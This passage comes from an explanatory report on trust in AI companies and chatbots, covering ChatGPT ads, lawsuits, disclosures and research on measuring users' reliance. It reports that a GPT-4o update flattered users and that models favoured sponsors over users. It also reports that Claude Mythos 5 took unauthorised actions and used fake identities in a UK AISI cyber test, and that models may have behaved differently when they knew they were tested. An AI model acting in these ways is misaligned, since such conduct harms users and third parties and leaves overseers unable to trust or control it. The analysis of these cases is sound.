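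OpenAI made several promises about these ads, and two outside groups have produced relevant evidence. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) describes a test of 50,006 prompts about buying things. Deda ran the test for SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing tools and has bought ChatGPT ads itself. A team of four researchers used 91 simulated accounts to collect 3,602 ads, and Communicate Online summarises their work in *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

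| OpenAI's promise | What outsiders found |
|---|---|
| Ads carry labels and stay separate from answers | Every ad in Deda's sample sat below the answer, and the four researchers also found clear separation |
| Advertisers cannot see users' chats | SE Ranking could not see which conversations its own ads appeared in |
| Ads do not influence answers | Answers cited the advertiser's website in 3.63% of cases and named the brand in 4.44% |
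| No ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics | Ads followed 28.69% of healthcare prompts and 28.76% of prompts on news and politics |

The evidence supports the first two promises fairly well. On the third, the low percentages are what we would expect if advertisers couldn't pay to appear in answers, but there is no baseline to compare them with. A rate of 3.63% would be worrying if an advertiser would have appeared in 2% of answers without paying, but it would show no sign of favouritism if the advertiser would have appeared in 5%. An outsider could ask the same questions before and after a company starts to advertise, and compare the change with the change for similar companies that don't advertise. Comparing free accounts with ad-free paid ones would be easier, but it would miss any bias that OpenAI had trained into a model used for both.

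OpenAI's main safeguard against ads influencing ChatGPT's answers is technical. One system writes the answer and another reads the conversation and picks an ad, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Two sets of experiments show what could happen if this separation failed or OpenAI gave it up, though neither shows that advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers now. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by doctors. A drug ad raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%, even though the ad was clearly labelled. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in situations where the company's interests conflicted with the user's. Most models sacrificed the user's interests in many of these situations,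 and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product costing almost twice as much 83% of the time.

A prudent company would also have kept the advertising system separate from the one that produces answers. With the two separated, a fault in the advertising system can't delay an answer, and users might leave if they suspected that advertisers were buying the answers.

The fourth promise has fared worst. Deda's prompts were all about buying things, and many of those on news and politics were about newspaper subscriptions, so some of these ads probably did not appear near a sensitive conversation. Still, the University of Sydney (2026) described the January pledge as covering topics "such as health and politics", with no exception for prompts about shopping. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by October the company was describing safeguards that help keep ads out of "emotionally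 vulnerable, sensitive, or otherwise unsuitable contexts". OpenAI decides what is unsuitable, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken this version. By August, OpenAI had also begun accepting some health and finance advertisers, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the advertising rules since March.

In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) noted in February that OpenAI reserved the right to "evolve" its ad programme, which he called a hole wide enough for a truck. One apparent change since then has favoured users. In February, OpenAI matched ads to people's past chats as well as the current one. At the end of August, as ads were arriving in Europe, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that the company was using only the current conversation.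 If that holds in every country, OpenAI gave up some valuable targeting, although privacy law may have left it little choice in Europe.

OpenAI is piloting outside checks in which two measurement firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, assess "brand suitability", meaning whether an ad appears beside something that would embarrass the advertiser. Advertisers, who can withdraw their money, are getting an independent check, but users have no equivalent check on whether answers are independent of advertising. The conflict also affects users unevenly, because those who pay for a better plan can avoid the ads. Among the simulated accounts, the odds of seeing an ad fell by about 18% for each extra $10,000 of household income, though the researchers could not tell why.

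Two rivals have refused ad revenue. Anthropic has promised to keep its Claude chatbot free of ads, which costs it less because it earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers. Perplexity, an AI search company, dropped ads in February 2026 after running them for more than a year, according to the blog of Deep Marketing, a marketing firm. Perplexity's decision is better evidence of trustworthiness because it gave up income it already had. But the executive quoted there said that ads make users doubt the answers, which is a business reason to drop them.

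### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A chatbot that agrees with people can be more pleasant to use but worse for them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it praise poor ideas, encourage anger and endorse impulsive decisions. Users posted examples and mocked it. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

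The longer post describes how the fault arose. During training, a model learns to produce answers that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The company thought this had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It called this "the wrong call" and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it has no measurements to prove them.

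No law forced OpenAI to withdraw the update, but a prudent company would have done so once the model was being publicly mocked. The post is better evidence of integrity. OpenAI could have just blamed a technical error, but it disclosed that it had overruled its own testers, which made it look worse and could help anyone who later sued it. But the account may have been incomplete. In November 2025 Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times*, citing employees, that people in the trial had been more likely to come back to the flattering version every day. If so, OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer that version, and the post mentioned only that users seemed to like it.

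In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Some users were distressed to lose the older model, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. That decision doesn't show whether OpenAI was respecting their wishes or trying to keep their subscriptions. A clearer test would be a change that OpenAI expected to make people use ChatGPT less, with figures to support that expectation.

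### The wrongful-death suits

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI in California (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide, and that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o to launch it sooner. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed that month, four of them over deaths.

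These are the claims of opposing parties, and by the end of 2025 no court had decided which were true. The withdrawn update can't have contributed to the death of the boy in the *Raine* case, because he died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released it. The suit concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not withdraw.

In another case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law, so the judge did not decide whether the app had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before that question was decided.

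The number of lawsuits against a company is a poor measure of its guilt. The suits may be more useful for the internal messages they can force the company to disclose. They also help show whether it made improvements before or after it was sued. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the *Raine* suit became public. The controls may well protect children, but they are weak evidence of benevolence, since any company facing such a case would want to be seen acting.

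### Admitting what a model did

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, discovered that some had gone beyond a cybersecurity exercise and acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI disclosed this on 4 August, attributing 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to an OpenAI model. It found no resulting harm. In a bland statement that day, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about testing and said it was making its own inquiries.

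Anthropic published the results on 23 October in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside a separate report from the institute. It confirmed that its model had taken unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic could have left most of the blame with the institute, which had enabled internet access and turned off safeguards. Instead, it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports. This was candid, but the institute had already published the main facts, so denying them would have been foolish.

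A reader can also compare the two reports on a question where Anthropic had an interest in the answer. Newer models behaved better, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised that they were being tested.

Anthropic's handling of four other incidents is better evidence, because the company found them in its own records. It disclosed three on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, told everyone affected, and gave METR wide access to investigate. A less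 scrupulous company might have kept quiet, although silence was riskier than usual in the month OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

The day Anthropic published that assessment, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had released the successor to Mythos 5 without giving it to the institute, the first time it had done so. The public therefore had less outside evidence about the new model, even though Anthropic had been open about the old one.

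### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but it linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which excluded claims made after the journey. Moffatt booked two flights and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused.

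*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that in February 2023 an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline offered Moffatt a $200 coupon but not the refund. When Moffatt brought a claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

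Air Canada admitted the mistake privately and promptly, but compensated its customer, Moffatt, only because it had to. It had little financial reason to pay sooner, since paying at the outset would have cost $650.88 and losing added only $161.14 in interest and fees. Leaving aside staff time and bad publicity, an airline saves money by refusing every such claim if fewer than about 80% of customers would take theirs to a tribunal. Most people would probably give up well before that, so a deployer that refunds customers without a fight gives them evidence of its integrity. Correcting the chatbot is weaker evidence, because a prudent company would do that anyway to prevent more claims.

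The case is famous partly because it is simple, but its legal weight is modest. Business Law Today notes that it was not a court decision. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, considered the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Later rulings have not all gone the same way. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California decided in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against the supplier of employers' screening software, as well as the employers. Like the *Garcia* ruling, this one let a claim proceed without deciding whether it was true.

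In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for the developer in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement, and the host sued for defamation. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because the company had warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes and because the journalist had not believed the claim. Moffatt, by contrast, had reasonably believed the airline and spent money as a result.

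A deployer could respond to these cases by warning that its chatbot may be wrong. The warning would be honest, but it could leave customers to pay for the company's mistakes. The travel agency could instead promise to honour any price or cancellation rule that its assistant states, up to a published limit, and report each year how many claims it received and paid. It would lose money whenever the assistant was wrong, and customers could see whether it had kept its promise.

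## How do researchers measure whether trust is appropriate?

Promises, audits and safety records are evidence about whether a company deserves trust. To find out whether users trust it too much or too little, researchers also have to measure the users' trust. Most have used questionnaires and experiments to study trust in AI systems and their advice, rather than in the companies behind them.

### Trust questionnaires

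The most common method is a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use one. The most popular is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements express trust and five express distrust. Researchers who study AI usually just replace "system" with "AI", and few check whether the altered scale still works.

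Jian and colleagues saw trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, so many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12. But an early validation study, on automation, found two separate dimensions. Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on AI with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, and one of the two systems performed badly. The bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A single dimension fitted the ratings poorly. Two dimensions fitted better, although one standard measure of fit was still well outside the recommended range.

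Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately. A customer might find a travel assistant very useful but suspect it of favouring certain hotels, and so give every statement a 6. Her combined score would be 4.3, almost the same as that of someone with no opinion who answers 4 throughout. Customers like her may be the users a company most needs to hear from, though they are probably uncommon, since people who scored high on trust usually scored low on distrust (the correlation was −0.70).

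A trust score records only how someone feels about a system, so a high score doesn't show that the system deserves trust. A 6 out of 7 could be reasonable for an excellent medical assistant but dangerous for a poor one. Researchers can learn more by changing the system's quality and checking whether the scores change with it, which is the test of warranted trust that Jacovi and colleagues proposed. In the video experiment they did, and whether the AI performed well or badly accounted for 45% of the variation in trust. But an error like treating 50 as bigger than 5,000 is easy to notice. An assistant that adds 5% to the price of every hotel without telling the user would be a harder test.

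Scores are also a weak guide to what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who reported more willingness to rely on an AI followed its advice more often, but their scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

### Decide, see the advice, decide again

Researchers therefore watch behaviour too. In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer, which may differ from the first. The researcher knows the correct answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 20 of them used this design.

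Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, derived two measures from it:

> Relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

> Relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

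Scores for AI reliance and self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. Researchers need both scores because someone who always copies the AI gets 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, while someone who always ignores its advice gets the reverse.

Here is an example with 100 yes-or-no questions, in which the person never changes an answer that the AI shares.

| First answer and AI advice | Cases | What the person does | Right at the end |
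|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | Switches in 21 | 21 |
| Only the person right | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | | 75 |

Her relative AI reliance is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70, and her relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. The advice raised her accuracy from 60% to 75%, but the AI alone would have got 80% of the answers right, so she would have done better to copy it every time.

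Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. For the pair to beat the AI alone, the person has to save more answers by rejecting bad advice than she loses by rejecting good advice. In the example, she saves four and loses nine. If she still rejected nine good pieces of advice, she would have to reject all ten bad ones just to reach 81%.

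The two measures leave out the 60 cases in which she and the AI agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whether she was relying on the AI or on herself. Many older studies include such cases. Counted that way, she followed right advice in 71 of 80 cases (89%) and wrong advice in 16 of 20 (80%), but in ten of those 16 she would have given the same wrong answer without the AI.

The two measures also show why more trust is not necessarily better. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who trusted the AI more accepted more of the good advice they needed, but they also rejected less of the bad advice.

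Some studies use a single figure, the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overruled wrong advice. This figure can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a more persuasive design makes people five percentage points more likely to agree with whatever it recommends. They will follow right advice in four more cases and wrong advice in one more, so the figure will rise by three percentage points. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the combined figure by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the researchers looked separately at right and wrong advice, they found no sign that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

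### Calibration

An AI that reports how confident it is in each answer is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Similarly, a user's trust is calibrated if it matches how trustworthy the system is.

To compare trust with accuracy, researchers need to measure both in the same unit. A trust score of 5.6 out of 7 doesn't mean that someone believes the AI is right 80% of the time, though both are four-fifths of the maximum. Researchers can instead ask people to estimate how often the AI is right. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment with three tasks in which the researchers fixed the AI's accuracy in advance, so they could compare participants' beliefs with a known figure. Many other studies don't measure beliefs at all. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026),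 researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI, even though trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour.

Good calibration on average may not help a user much. Suppose a travel assistant gets 45 of 50 simple bookings right and 35 of 50 complicated ones. A user who gives every booking an 80% chance of being right is correct on average, but she doesn't know which bookings to check. If she instead expects 90% on simple bookings and 70% on complicated ones, she is still well calibrated, and she also knows that the complicated ones need more checking.

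### Following too often, or following at the wrong times

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two problems in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare a person's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, reasons perfectly about it, and chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's.

For example, the person and the AI disagreed on 40 of the 100 questions above. She went with the AI on 27 of those, rightly on 21 and wrongly on six. For simplicity, we can assume that each question contains enough information for a perfect reasoner to tell who is right.

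| Decision-maker | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI, the better of the two sources | 80 |
| Ideal: follows the AI in exactly the 30 disagreements where it is right | 90 |
| Ideal, but allowed to follow the AI in only 27 disagreements | 87 |
| The actual person | 75 |

The three-answer gap between 90 and 87 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or, in her case, slightly too rarely. The 12-answer gap between 87 and 75 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases because she can't tell when to follow it. To allow comparisons between experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that teamwork could add, which here is the ten answers between 80 and 90. Her losses are then 0.3 and 1.2.

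The older way of counting would lead to a different diagnosis, overreliance, because she ended up agreeing with wrong advice in 16 of her 25 final mistakes. Yet she would have done better by always following the AI. Guo and colleagues point out this contradiction in the usual definition. Warning her to trust the AI less might make her results worse, whereas helping her spot its mistakes could make them much better.

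Her choices about when to follow the AI were slightly better than random. If she had followed it in 27 disagreements picked at random, she could have expected 73.5 right answers, about one and a half fewer than she got.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law school admission questions and found that participants had followed the AI slightly too often, as the original researchers suspected. But this lowered their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from failing to distinguish the cases where they should follow the AI from those where they shouldn't. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from also using their answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together, whatever the participants did.

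The weak point is the ideal decision-maker, because every hotel review is different and nobody knows how much such a decision-maker could learn from one. Guo and colleagues mainly used an estimate that is too high, since it assumes the ideal decision-maker could know the pattern of right answers in the data. They then checked their conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. If the information gave no clue to who was right, the best policy in the example would be to follow the AI every time, and nobody could get more than 80.

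### How people judge trustworthiness

None of these measures explains why someone misjudged a system. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which adapts psychological theories of how people judge one another's personalities. Users can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, such as a company's logo, a published accuracy figure or a colleague's opinion. The inference is accurate only if four conditions hold.

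| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail for the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The cue goes with real trustworthiness | A friendly manner is as easy to give a bad assistant as a good one |
| Availability | The user can get at the cue | The contracts with hotels are secret |
| Detection | The user notices it | The rule on commissions sits behind a faint link |
| Utilisation | The user interprets it correctly and gives it the right weight | One pleasant holiday outweighs a test of 10,000 bookings |

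The remedy depends on which condition fails. Publishing more documents helps if the cue was unavailable, but not if customers already have it and misread it. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing some participants a prominent accuracy figure and then asking whether they remember it. Participants who don't remember it probably never noticed it, while those who remember it but ignore it gave it too little weight.

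The model also allows for differences between users. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a system that correctly classifies 95% of melanomas on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both want at least 90%, the system is trustworthy only for the first, so different levels of trust would be accurate for each. Researchers who compared everyone's trust with the system's average accuracy would wrongly conclude that at least one of the patients had misjudged it.

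Schlicker and colleagues' model lets each user set the standard, so they accept that a system becomes more trustworthy to someone who lowers her standards. They reasonably suggest that doing so can help people who expect machines to be perfect. But a customer who no longer expects privacy could also count as appropriately trusting a company that is careless with her data. Researchers who use the model should therefore record what people expect as well as whether the system meets those expectations.

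Judgements also spread from person to person. A certifier assesses a system and issues a label, a hospital buys the system because of the label, and a patient trusts it because the hospital does. If the certifier was wrong, all three may be wrong, and researchers who interviewed only the patient would not learn why.

Schlicker and colleagues offer a theory rather than an experiment, and they think nobody can measure a system's actual trustworthiness perfectly. But their approach is the easiest of these to extend to companies, because they count the company behind a system among the system's characteristics. A user's cues could therefore include a promise the company kept or an auditor's report. The two reliance measures can show whether a user accepts good hotel recommendations, but not whether she is right to give the agency her passport details.

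### What the experiments leave out

The standard experiment works only if the researcher knows the right answer, which is a reasonable assumption for fake reviews. But many people now want personal and moral advice from chatbots, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that such advice may have no single correct answer. If a user asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, nobody can sort its reply into the table of 100 cases.

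Trust also requires a person to have something to lose, and study participants rarely do. Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 for taking part and 12 cents for each correct answer, so getting all 16 reviews right added €1.92. Real users may check more carefully when their own savings are at stake, but they are often tired or in a hurry, which may make them check less.

Researchers need many examples of bad advice to measure how people respond to it. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was normally right 86% of the time, but they picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, so copying its advice would have been no more accurate than tossing a coin. A participant who suspected that the AI was poor would have been correct about these reviews, but the measure would still have counted each piece of good advice she rejected as a failure to rely on the AI.

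Asking people to answer first may make them cling to their answer. Schemmer and colleagues think this could help explain why participants accepted so little good advice. Few people outside a laboratory write down their own answer before asking a chatbot, but if researchers skip this step, they can't tell whether the AI persuaded someone or the person would have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues suggest predicting each person's first answer from the answers of other people who worked without AI, but this would also be an approximation.

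Sessions are usually short, which makes individual results unreliable. Suppose a participant sees 16 reviews, half of them with wrong advice, and is right about half the time alone. That leaves only about four cases for measuring her self-reliance, so one lucky guess would change her score by about 25 percentage points. Averages across a few hundred participants are much steadier, but they can't show how trust develops over months, which Raees and Papangelis say researchers have seldom studied. They also found that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Results from these studies may not apply to a radiologist who has used the same system every day for a year.

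### Measures for agents

The standard experiment is least suited to agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as searching for flights, comparing them and paying. The user doesn't plan the whole trip first and then compare her answer with the agent's. Besides judging the result, she has to decide whether the agent should have taken an action at all, as *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an agent, points out. For example, an agent might send a well-written email without permission.

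One approach is to plant a mistake and count how many people catch it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the prompts that ask programmers to approve each command before its coding agent runs it. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among routine ones. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that an experiment with 16 questions could easily miss.

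Like relative self-reliance, the test measures whether people reject something they should reject. It has no equivalent of relative AI reliance, so a tester who refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands. It does report that real users approve 97% of prompts, but that could be excellent judgement if at least 97% of commands are safe. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check, which it said blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. These are reasons to doubt the exact rate, but the method is good, and others could repeat it with safe commands included in the scoring.

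Researchers can also ask people to review an agent's finished work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) recorded whether participants found errors in an agent's answers, how long they took and how confident they felt. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their overall accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been without the display. A questionnaire that asked only about confidence would therefore have made the display look like a success. The experiment had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

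The researchers had also observed earlier that people often changed their minds about what would count as a correct result while watching the agent work. A researcher who fixes the answer in advance may therefore mark users wrong for accepting results they had decided they wanted.

Other measures track what users do during the task. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures how often people step in, how many steps they take themselves compared with the agent, and whether they hand control back afterwards. These figures describe oversight but don't show whether it was needed. A user who never steps in may be careless, or the agent may have made no mistakes. Reliance on an agent also can't be measured on a single scale. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users more often let the agent work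 without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often. Counting only approvals would suggest that these users had stopped paying attention.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) proposes a test that separates respect for the user's wishes from competence. Participants read logs of a simulated week in which the agent always gets the right result, but in some logs it acts when the user wanted it to ask first, or keeps asking when she wanted it to act. They rate their trust after days 2, 4 and 7. Because the results are always right, a bad outcome can't explain a fall in ratings. This comes closer than most measures to testing trust in an agent's integrity, although the participants are reading about somebody else's week.

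All these methods have difficulty detecting mistakes that nobody notices at the time. Participants in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegated work goes wrong, expected more severe failures to be harder to notice. If they are right, measures that depend on users' reports will miss many of the failures that matter most. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) suggests running a coding agent several times on the same problem to see whether it gives the same solution, then tracking whether programmers later undo or amend the changes they accepted. A travel agency could similarly check, a month after each trip, whether the customer had to rebook anything she had approved.

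## Does users' trust follow the evidence?

If users' trust follows the evidence, it should be higher for better answers and better companies, and it should rise or fall as they get better or worse. Researchers have tested this mostly for answers. Most of what we know about trust in companies comes from opinion polls, which often measure trust in the industry as a whole.

### Confidence in a chatbot's answers

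A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which is often a reasonable guide to whether the answer is right. Users rarely see this probability and have to judge by the answer's wording, which can sound just as sure at 46% as at 95%. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers.

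The study recruited 301 people online in the United States. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 had answered, and others saw trivia questions that GPT-4o mini had answered. Each answer came with an explanation, and participants estimated the probability that the answer was right. Few were experts in the exam subjects, so most had little besides the explanation to judge by.

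With ordinary explanations, participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The models' own probabilities were also a better guide to which answers were right than participants' judgments were. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The choice of questions may account for some of the overestimate. To cover a wide range of model confidence, the researchers picked questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time, so anyone used to a more reliable chatbot would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why longer explanations made participants more confident.

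In a second experiment, the explanations opened with words expressing low, medium or high confidence. When these words matched the model's own probability, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is more useful than raising or lowering their trust overall. This benefit depends on developers, who train the models to phrase their answers and may prefer an assistant that sounds confident.

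Whether users' trust follows the evidence also depends on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites earlier studies of factual questions in which models scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on this, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut its error rate to 5% only by withholding more than half of its correct answers. When a model has high confidence in a wrong answer, reporting that confidence faithfully will still mislead users.

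The models in the Steyvers experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and current ones make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't guarantee that users are now better at judging when to trust them. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites older automation research that found people become more inclined to trust a tool that usually performs well, which makes its occasional failures harder for them to notice.

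### When doctors see a citation

Many assistants now cite sources, which should help users check the assistants' answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each answered 16 exam-style questions, then saw an answer and sources from CORA, an assistant built on Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model from 2025. The doctors judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, then gave a final answer.

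The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They accepted CORA's advice in 64.3% of cases where they were initially wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where they were initially right and it was wrong. But their behaviour depended heavily on the citations. The table covers the 219 cases in which only the doctor or only CORA was right at first.

| Doctor's view of the citations | Cases | CORA was right | Doctor gave way |
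|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 144 | 121 (84%) | 108 (75%) |
| None supported it | 75 | 50 (67%) | 19 (25%) |

A supportive citation was a sign that CORA was right, but the doctors treated it as a much stronger sign than it was. They deferred to CORA three times as often when they saw one, although CORA was right only about a quarter more often. When CORA's wrong answer seemed to have support, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 when it didn't.

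The doctors were also too sceptical of answers without support, since CORA was right in two-thirds of those disagreements. The study's counts imply that CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, so the doctors would have done better on these questions by copying it. This doesn't mean they should copy it in a clinic, where patients don't come with a list of possible answers.

Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see its citation as supporting it, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 cases. Even so, the results suggest that a citation can make people more trusting without making them much better at spotting mistakes.

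### Warnings, explanations and thinking first

Developers often display a standing warning that their chatbot can make mistakes. It appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so at best it can lower trust overall, but it can't show a user which answer to doubt. A randomised trial published in *Medical Education* in 2026 and cited in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reported in its title that such warnings "fail".

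More specific help seems to work better. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment in which security prompts and guidelines made programmers less likely to use insecure code from an AI model. In another experiment, people who saw several answers from a model, some of them contradictory, relied on it less when it was wrong and understood more. Unlike a general warning, contradictory answers give users a reason to check a particular claim.

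Explanations have a poorer record. In the experiment described in the previous section, they made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them tell its good advice from bad.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them answer first or wait for the AI's suggestion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lists this approach, called "cognitive forcing", among the main remedies for overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that people followed fewer wrong suggestions with cognitive forcing than with explanations, though they disliked the most effective designs. That is a benefit, but it could reflect general caution as well as better judgement. Thinking first is also not a complete safeguard, since the doctors in the CORA study answered every question themselves before seeing its advice.

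### What users learn from experience

Experience can correct users' trust if they notice mistakes. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and interviewed four. One interviewee had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up some of its references and found that they didn't exist. He stopped trusting it for complex work. His trust followed the evidence, partly because a missing reference is easy to recognise.

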